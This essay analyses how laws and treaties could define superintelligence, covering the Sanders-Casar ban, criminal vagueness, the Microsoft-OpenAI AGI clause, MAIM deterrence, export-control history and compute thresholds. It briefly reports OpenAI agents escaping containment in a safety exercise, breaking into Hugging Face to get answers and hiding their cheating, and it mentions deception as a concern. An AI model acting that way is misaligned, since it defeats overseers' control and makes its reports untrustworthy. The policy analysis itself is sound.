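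No laboratory can test the second part directly. Testers can measure hacking, persuasion and planning separately, but somebody has to judge whether these abilities together are enough to overthrow a government. That depends on how many copies of the system are running and who is defending against it.

This test of power also differs from the one in the state-power definition. An AI that found every Russian submarine would transform the military balance without being able to disempower humanity, so the second part wouldn't cover it. The American government is also the only one in the summary, and other countries would presumably want to change that before copying the wording into a treaty.

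### The precursor traits

Another part of the bill might matter more for the next few years. Del Schlangen pointed out in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026 that the bill also bans any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system with any one of them would be banned. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally.

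The first trait is an AI system's capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

Schlangen argues that this would outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors' own press release introducing the bill said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". But a press release wouldn't bind a court, and the research trait is less clear than Schlangen suggests. No current model seems to qualify if automating "the process" means automating all of it. If automating part of it is enough, the definition might also cover software that adjusts a model's training settings automatically,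 which is older than ChatGPT. "Greatly accelerate" is also hard to apply. Even after a long study of Anthropic, METR was uncertain how much AI had sped up the company's research.

But Schlangen's conclusion doesn't need the research trait. Frontier models can hack, and they can deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, broke into the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. Sanders mentioned the incident when he announced the bill. If one trait is enough, the objection succeeds against the text that Schlangen quotes.

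The sponsors may not mind very much, since they want to stop the most advanced work anyway. According to their summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer might be able to keep a model by removing them. That could be very hard, because much of what makes a model good at breaking into software also makes it good at repairing it. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but a model that can design a drug may also be able to help design a poison.

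Sanders's main argument for drawing the line early is that it is irresponsible to let AI companies build more advanced products when they admit they are losing control of the ones they have. "You hit the brakes," he said of a car racing towards a cliff. Casar objects to letting companies decide based on their own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

I think the best argument for listing precursors at all is that the law has to apply before the harm occurs. Criminal law mostly punishes people afterward, and a government that a superintelligence had overthrown couldn't prosecute anybody. Nuclear law applies early by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, long before anyone has a bomb. But an inspector can weigh plutonium and measure how enriched uranium is, and has nothing comparable to measure in a model that "could lead to" superintelligence.

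### Fair notice when the penalty is prison

The bill would require companies to submit their plans to the new department before development and get its final approval before public deployment, with a board of experts advising. But to convict in a criminal trial, an American jury must find every element of the offence proved beyond reasonable doubt, so jurors with no training in AI could end up deciding whether a system was a superintelligence.

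The US Constitution requires criminal laws to give fair notice. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court said that ordinary people must be able to understand what a criminal law prohibits, and that the law must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. New technology can make it unclear what a law covers. William McBoyle moved a stolen aeroplane across state lines, and prosecutors charged him under a 1919 law about stolen motor vehicles, which covered any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Although an aeroplane fits those words, the Court threw out the conviction in 1931 because in everyday speech a vehicle was something that ran on land.

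Everyday usage is becoming a less helpful guide to what "superintelligence" means. Roll Call reports that President Trump prefers the word to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, now titles its web page on AI "Super intelligence". Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* uses the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions", a much lower bar than exceeding them in most domains. A definition written into a law overrides everyday meaning, so these uses wouldn't change what the bill bans, but they would make a law or treaty that didn't define the word almost useless.

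Vague words don't automatically make a criminal law invalid. American antitrust law has sent people to prison for restraining trade unreasonably, and in 1913 the Supreme Court accepted that a person's fate may depend on judging a matter of degree correctly. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), however, it struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to assess that risk by imagining a typical version of the crime, without looking at what the defendant had done. The first part of the superintelligence definition concerns measurable performance. The second part, especially "could lead to", looks more vulnerable to a challenge because a jury would have to imagine what a system might do.

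A vague criminal law is usually less unfair if it requires a guilty state of mind, because that protects people who made an honest mistake. But Schlangen notes that the bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, and every leading developer knows that its next model might be near the threshold. An engineer who went ahead in good faith could still look reckless afterwards. The obvious remedy is to let companies ask the department in advance and to protect anyone who relies on its answer.

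A vague definition also matters less when it is mainly used to decide what to test. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. This wording is nearly as vague as Sanders and Casar's, but nobody would go to prison because of how officials interpreted "most". If they misjudged a borderline model, they would waste some time on a test or miss something they should have studied.

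### Rules and standards

In his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished precise laws (rules) from broad ones (standards) by when someone works out the details. Lawmakers work out the details of a rule before people act, for example by banning driving above 55 miles an hour. If they instead ban driving at an excessive speed, which is a standard, a court decides afterwards what speed was excessive.

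A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to find the right number. A standard costs more each time people use it, because drivers, lawyers and judges all have to work out what it means. On cost alone, the rule is better if

extra cost of writing the rule < number of uses × saving per use

Millions of drivers use a speed limit every day, which easily justifies the effort of choosing one. Very few companies train frontier models. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten of them each make five decisions a year that depend on the law, and that a rule lasts 15 months before it needs rewriting. The rule would be used about 62 times. If a good rule costs $20 million more to develop than a standard, it has to save about $320,000 per use to be worth writing. This illustrates why a standard tends to be better when the threshold changes quickly. Lawmakers would have to pay for a new rule every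 year or two, and each version would guide few decisions.

Kaplow also notes that under a standard people have to guess where the line is, and cautious people stay well back from it. Supporters of the bill might welcome that, since they want companies to stay well away from superintelligence. But the company that most needs restraining is the least cautious one, which would go closest to the line.

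The bill uses both approaches. Its figure of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is a rule, and its definition of superintelligence is a standard that the new department could gradually turn into rules as it decided cases.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence only to the technology OpenAI built before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. By 2025 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, and one vote by that board could in principle have cut Microsoft off from every later model.

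In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Accountants can measure past profits, but this test required a forecast of what the systems could earn. Profit also has little to do with intelligence. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising. And if two companies both had highly capable AI and competed hard on price, neither might ever make that much.

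In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made a declaration matter less by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft, and could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030, so OpenAI still had a reason to declare AGI early.

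OpenAI and Microsoft changed their deal again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how its technology develops. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Little or nothing in the published terms now seems to depend on AGI.

| Version | What settled the matter | Easier to decide | Harder to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A decision by OpenAI's board | Whether AGI had officially arrived, since one board could vote | Whether the board was right, since OpenAI stood to gain |
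| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | How close OpenAI was, at least from profits already earned | What a system could earn in future, and whether it was intelligent |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, verified by an expert panel | Disputes between the companies, since neither judged alone | What the panel would accept, since the announcement gave no test |
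| April 2026 | Dates and a cap on payments | When each right and payment ends | Nothing about AGI |

The two companies were rich, had excellent lawyers and only one relationship to regulate, and had every reason to find a workable definition. After seven years, they mostly replaced the word "AGI" with dates, which worked because they were dividing up money. Sanders and Casar can't rely on dates, because the danger they are worried about could arrive before any date they chose, or long after it.

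## What if rival states cannot tell where the line is?

OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their contract, and an American court could eventually decide what "most" means in a criminal law. Rival governments have no court they would all obey. A government that thinks another has gone too far with AI can protest, tolerate it or use force.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of force could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds. Rivals would start by spying, then secretly tamper with the project's training data or software. If that failed, they could openly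 attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

A project becomes a target if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The risk is that the owner might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. Neither danger is defined by a measured threshold, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations or a loss of 0.70. Each government therefore has to judge the strategic impact of a rival's unfinished project, and one frightened government is enough to start an attack.

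Nuclear deterrence has a much clearer trigger than MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a government can see missiles coming and knows who fired them. For MAIM to be as dependable, rivals would need a line that both sides recognise, a way to see the other side approaching it, and enough time to act.

### A line both sides recognise

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose "intelligence recursion" as a line, meaning fully autonomous AI research rather than AI that helps human researchers. This is a sensible choice because automated research is the most plausible way for one country to get far ahead.

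A developer can approach full automation gradually. If AI did 70% of a laboratory's research last year, 80% this spring and 85% now, no single increase would seem to justify a war. Delaney calls this "salami-slicing". Anthropic rewrote its own threshold for automated research several times in three years, and people who had read the same policy still disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold. Two hostile governments would probably find it even harder to agree.

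The line also depends on the capabilities of both countries. Delaney notes that supremacy depends on the gap between them, so there is no point at which reaching superintelligence a week early brings it. An American project could therefore become intolerable to China without improving any faster, if Chinese developers lost access to foreign chips and fell behind.

Even defensive measures are ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. They see a project that nobody can sabotage as a threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND recommends the opposite, hardening and dispersing AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it. A rival government could see an underground data centre as a bid for dominance or a sensible precaution,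 depending on which theory it believes.

### Seeing a rival approach

Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are serving chatbot users or automating AI research. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are also poor guides to progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

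A state could see a threat that isn't there or miss a real one. In Arnold's example, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when in fact it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They could also miss a new kind of model altogether. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 5% of a rival's large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that an intelligence agency flags 90% of those but also 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be false.

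METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence of how hard it is to tell where the line is. Even with weeks of access and the company's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much progress had sped up. A foreign spy would have less access and would have to worry about deliberate deception.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do them, reporting only whether a site complied and revealing no secrets. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to let inspectors in. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state has to know that its rival has crossed the line before it can carry out its threat, and it needs the inspections to find out. The state could instead threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres, but that would be blackmail and the rival might well resist.

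Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government with a rehearsed plan for attacking data centres is more likely to act on a false alarm than one without.

### Time to act

Researchers disagree about how much warning a state would get. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years between the start of fully automated research and superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. MIRI thinks the process could plausibly be too fast for a rival to identify and respond to. It also doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

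A delay may still be enough. If the leader is six months ahead, an attack that sets it back six months removes the lead. But the leader would then have reason to suspect that the attacker wanted to win the race rather than stop it.

The difficulty gets worse if people recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive. Suppose a government believes that a rival's lead will become decisive at some point in the next twenty months, with every month equally likely. If it will accept only a 10% chance of acting too late, it has to act within two months. If it acts at the two-month mark, it has a 90% chance of acting early, by nine months on average, and the two sides could have spent that time negotiating.

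In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, governments can usually afford to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this with a simple model, in which a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage if that fails, and *I* is the cost of attacking. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the prize must be worth at least 122 to justify an attack when *π* is 90%, and at least 9,100 when *π* is 10%. A first strike is therefore much harder to justify when the enemy can reliably retaliate. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, however, the loser can't retaliate and is left with almost nothing, so waiting isn't safe.

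That result depends on the assumption that AGI would overcome nuclear deterrence, which James Fearon disputes. If he is right, a state that fell behind could still protect itself, but its leaders might not know that. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever the facts are.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks the long ambiguous period before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster, more open race might be safer because it would end the ambiguity sooner. But a faster race would also leave less time to check each warning.

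### How uncertainty could cause a war

Fearon argued in 1995 that one reason states fight when a deal would leave both better off is that each has private information about its own strength. Rendall and colleagues apply this to AI, whose military value two governments could easily judge differently.

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both know that A would win 60% of the time, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 70. Now suppose A has a new AI system and thinks it would win 80% of the time, while B thinks A would win only 50%. A won't accept less than 70 and B won't give up more than 60, so there is no deal. A could try to prove its strength, but if its advantage comes from a flaw it has found in B's military network, B would fix the flaw as soon as A revealed it. B might also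 have already broken into A's systems without A knowing.

A shift in power can cause a war even if neither side has secrets. In the earlier case, both sides know that A's chance of winning is 60%. If that chance will rise to 90% next year, B can get 30 by fighting now but nothing by fighting later. A can promise to leave B with 40 permanently, but next year it would have little reason to keep that promise. A rival whose AI was rapidly improving itself would present an extreme form of this problem.

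*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable. Fear of damaging its reputation might restrain the country today, but would matter much less once it could dominate everyone. Its leaders could also change, or come to want more as more became possible. Patell and Guest think a believable promise would be very hard to make if rivals were certain that the United States was about to gain such power.

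Uncertainty can make reassurance easier, though. China might doubt that AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States was about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy China's independence. If China gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance that all three were true would be 12.5%. If American promises lowered only the last to 25%, the overall chance would fall to about 6%, which might be low enough that China would not attack.

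Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. They think the risk would be higher if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly predicts what states would do. This is the product of a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

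### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line, though they accept that a threat to attack anyone who builds "AGI" would be too vague to work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

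A vague line works in these examples, but the acts are easy to recognise. Russia knows when its aircraft are in Polish airspace, and everyone notices a national blackout. The doubt is mostly about how the other side will respond. With AI, the two sides may also disagree about whether anything provocative has happened. A cautious state can stay well away from a border without knowing exactly where the guards will shoot, but it needs to know roughly where the border is. A developer that makes each new model a little better at research has no obvious place to stop.

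Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments can keep talking, and that a state can use minor sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. The warning works only if the rival recognises the sabotage. But *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends some cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them. If engineers mistake an attack for a software bug, they will fix the problem and carry on.

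### Sharing the decision

The 2026 work that supplied the state-power definition proposes extending MAIM into a "multi-sovereign system". An international organisation would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI into a few closely monitored sites and develop safe AI there, which states could use for approved purposes. Its early structure would resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put those industries under a shared authority in the 1950s.

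The organisation could punish a state by cutting off its access to the best models, and then to computing power. Member states would separately hold remote off-switches for the chips, which a minority of perhaps 30% could activate together. As a last resort, a single state could still attack a site.

The state-power definition wouldn't give these governments a usable line, because each could decide for itself what "substantially" reshapes power. They mostly wouldn't need the definition to provide one, because the working rule would ban AI research above a certain amount of compute outside the shared sites. Inspectors can check where chips are more easily than they can judge how a model affects the balance of power. MIRI similarly suggests that states draw the line at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, though this would delay some of AI's benefits.

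The compute threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved, so the organisation would take control of more and more ordinary research. The organisation itself could use "advanced AIs" only for limited purposes, so its members would also have to decide which models that term covered.

Sharing the decision could reduce false alarms. Suppose there are ten members, each with an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. If any one member could stop a project, a harmless project would face about a 40% chance of being stopped by mistake. If three had to agree, the chance would be about 1%. If each member had a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous project, at least three would do so about 99% of the time. In practice members would share intelligence and make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Under the last-resort option, one frightened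 government with missiles could also still act alone, which brings back the original problem.

Establishing the shared sites would be harder still. The plan is for France, Britain and the European Union to start a coalition and announce deliberately ambiguous thresholds for intervention, to push the United States and China to join. Until they did, the rest of the world would have to rely on the kind of vague threshold that the shared sites are meant to replace.

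*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient and letting progress continue, so that no trigger is needed. Mazarr's plan is similar but adds formal promises by states not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, none of which would give one country complete dominance. If he is wrong, resilience would also protect the project that other countries most needed to stop.

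### Is the race worth winning?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. A state would race only if it thought the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But then its rivals would have reason to attack first, losing control of the system would be catastrophic, and whoever controlled it could overthrow democracy at home.

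They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no need to race them. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the energy, chips and people it would need. Or the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that anyone who slowed down for safety would risk losing.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, both get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table swaps those last two numbers, but then no state would ever want to race.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

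10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%, so a little trust would be enough. The result depends heavily on the payoff a lone winner expects. If that payoff were 8 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 33% confident that its rival would not race. If it were 12, the state would do better to race whatever its rival did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, but only under certain conditions.

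Some leaders may value the outcomes differently from Katzke and Futerman. A ruler who expects to control the system personally might not see the loss of democracy as a harm.

They propose verification, which they expect to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, say nearly the opposite about AI in general. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems visibly different, for instance by using separate hardware.

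Events since 2024 support Vaynman and Volpe's view. GPT-6 Astra is a commercial product despite its "Critical" cyber rating. Separate hardware might help inspectors identify a missile-guidance system, but would do little to help them tell a bid for superintelligence from the training of a company's next chatbot.

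## How can rules be written for a line that moves?

Governments have tried to regulate a fast-moving technology before. After the Second World War, the United States began restricting exports of powerful computers because officials feared that other countries would use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes or hunt submarines. But these computers also had ordinary commercial uses, and newer models kept getting faster, so every limit soon became outdated.

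### Two decades of raising a speed limit

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputers jointly. At first they kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Less than two years later, when President Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. His administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS but settled with Japan on 1,500, which took effect in February 1994.

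In January 1996 the government set different limits for different countries. GAO, which audits for Congress, describes the new system in *Export Controls* (1998). Sales to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence. Sales to countries such as Russia and China needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and from 2,000 MTOPS for buyers with links to the military or to weapons programmes. The number of licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

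The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the limits again. The limit for Russia and China reached 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. The 2002 limit was nearly a thousand times the 1991 limit, a doubling about every 13 months, though the comparison is rough because the categories had changed.

The limit kept moving, and by then MTOPS was also a poor measure. Goodman and colleagues had warned that many military uses depended on how well computers communicated with one another, which MTOPS didn't reflect. Buyers could also link cheap machines together. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* defines a high-performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of "easily available" workstations or personal computers, and officials can hardly control exports of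 a cluster that buyers can assemble from office computers. In 2006 the United States switched to "adjusted peak performance", which gives ordinary processors a third of the weight of the specialised ones used in traditional supercomputers. The new limit started at 0.75 weighted teraflops and has risen since.

### When can any limit work?

Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for whether a workable limit exists at all. The limit has to be above *L*, the speed of the fastest computers that governments can't stop from spreading, or that the countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. It also has to be below *U*, the least speed that will do for an important military job that slower, uncontrollable computers can't manage:

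*L* < limit < *U*

In mid-1995 they put *L* at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses, mostly in weapons research, needed at least about 7,000, and another, which included defending ships against cruise missiles, needed at least about 10,000. So a limit of 6,000 would have worked. But they expected *L* to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, when a workable limit could no longer protect the first group, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Better software also tends to reduce the computing that a given job needs, so *U* falls while *L* rises.

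GAO thought the study had too little evidence for its value of *L*. Whether a computer is "uncontrollable" depends partly on how much governments will spend on tracking it, and Goodman and colleagues hadn't estimated that cost. GAO also found that China and Russia couldn't readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without restrictions. Officials couldn't explain why they had chosen 2,000 for military buyers when, according to their own study, nobody could control computers below 4,000.

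The upper bound was also doubtful. In 1998 the Department of Energy found that India and Pakistan might benefit from computers of only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, now that they had data from nuclear tests. A country building its first crude bomb could manage with personal computers.

The test transfers well to AI. *L* becomes the ability of the best model that anyone can download or that a rival already has, and *U* becomes the least ability that a given dangerous job needs. For attacks on recently patched browsers, the space between them has probably closed, since GLM 5.3 can build such attacks and anyone can download it. For jobs that only the newest models can do, the space lasts about as long as downloadable models take to catch up, which was roughly half a year in 2025. Few legislatures could pass a law in that time, but an agency that already had the power could act.

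### Why 8 kilograms lasts

Some thresholds hardly move. Since the 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency has treated 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out someone making a bomb.

The figure lasts because a chain reaction keeps going only if enough neutrons hit other nuclei before they escape, and engineers cannot change how plutonium nuclei behave. Skilled designers can still reduce the amount of plutonium needed by compressing it. The critical mass falls with the square of density, so doubling the normal density cuts the mass needed to a quarter. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg. In 1995 two American critics, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, argued that good designers could use much less and that the agency should lower its figure to 1 kg.

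So even this threshold is open to argument, but only within a factor of eight. If AI developers' efficiency rises sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by that much in 14 months. No known physical limit would stop the fall soon.

### Comparing a model with the best

When no fixed quantity is reliable, a law can define its target relative to the best models at the time. The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Training a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP only creates a presumption that it has them. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

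Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data and compute, the kinds of input it accepts, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The list also includes the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the European market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Annex XIII is therefore one of the few legal tests that cover a model's setting as well as its ability. But it measures commercial reach, so an intelligence service that used a model to break into foreign networks would count as one customer at most.

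A relative test keeps up with progress automatically, but it also stops covering older models whose abilities haven't changed. A law might cover every model within five points of the best score on Epoch's index. If the best score rises by about 13 points a year, as it has for open models, a model that ties for first place would fall outside the law in less than five months. A relative test also doesn't measure how dangerous models are. This law would cover the best model even if every model were harmless, and would exempt a model more than five points behind even if it could disable a power grid.

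### Reviewing the number

Lawmakers can keep a fixed number and promise to revisit it. California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. The European Commission can amend its own compute figure unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least every twelve months, and warned that governments tend to put reviews off until industry complains loudly enough. The Commerce Department said in 1990 that it would review its definition of a supercomputer annually, but the 195 MTOPS limit stood from the 1991 agreement until early 1994.

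Even a yearly review done on time may be too slow for AI. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a compute threshold will be six times too high just before each review. To keep the error below a factor of two, the agency would have to review the threshold about every four and a half months. A formula in the law could adjust it automatically, but the drafters would have to guess the rate. If they assumed sixfold and the actual rate was tenfold, the threshold would be almost five times too high after three years.

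A numerical threshold can also start to cover the wrong products. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that American limits on exporting AI chips to China had begun to affect general-purpose processors, because designers were improving their AI performance. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors appeared to need an expedited licence, whether or not officials had intended it.

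### Counting the company's money

Another approach is to regulate companies instead of models. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would apply to a developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past twelve months *and* had trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and advised one of the organisations behind it.

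Accountants already audit spending, and a large company can't escape a spending threshold by training efficiently. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's compute threshold, but using fewer chips for one model wouldn't shrink the company's research budget. The duties can also start before any model is finished, which is when automated AI research would be most worrying.

Spending thresholds go out of date. If efficiency rises sixfold in a year and chip prices stay the same, work that costs $1 billion in computing this year will cost about $170 million next year. The leading companies will probably keep spending more, so the threshold should still cover them, but it will miss more and more of the companies that follow.

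SB 27 applies only when both of its conditions are met, so it spares more harmless developers but misses more dangerous ones than a law that requires either. Suppose two independent tests each correctly flag 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones. A law that requires both flags will cover 64% of the dangerous models and 4% of the harmless ones, while a law that requires either will cover 96% and 36%. Requiring either suits light, early duties, such as telling a regulator about a training run, and requiring both suits a ban.

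### A speed limit on self-improvement

All these rules are meant to pick out a model or a company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limiting the rate of progress as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a federal law. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Those companies would assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block its training or release, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Capability thresholds would also block any model whose safety hadn't improved enough to match its abilities, so someone would still have to decide how much improvement is enough.

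The remaining principle, the speed limit, would require a wait before anyone could use a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes in full the passage where Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. He points out that AI companies have used AI for years to write routine code, so a ban on AI that helps to build AI would cover far too much. A waiting period sets a limit without requiring anyone to define when such help becomes full self-improvement.

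This kind of limit stays useful in one respect as AI development speeds up. If each model needs its predecessor's help, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait, even if training took no time.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait for itself, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep pace with competitors. Häggström calls the 14-day wait grossly inadequate. Over six more generations, it would gain only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait.

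Research wouldn't stop during a waiting period, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled waiting periods with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". These results depend on all the guesses in the forecasting model, but the reason for the small effect is sound whatever the exact numbers. A speed limit has a much larger effect if it also restricts older models or chips.

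SB 27 would do both to some extent. It combines a waiting period with a cap on the percentage of a developer's compute that can go to frontier research, starting on April 1, 2027. The wait restarts whenever the developer changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers), so nobody could avoid it by calling a new model an update. But a percentage cap allows more research compute as the developer's total compute grows. A company that uses 60% of its million chips for research would have to drop from 600,000 to 400,000 under a 40% cap. If it then bought another 500,000 chips, it could go back to using 600,000 for research.

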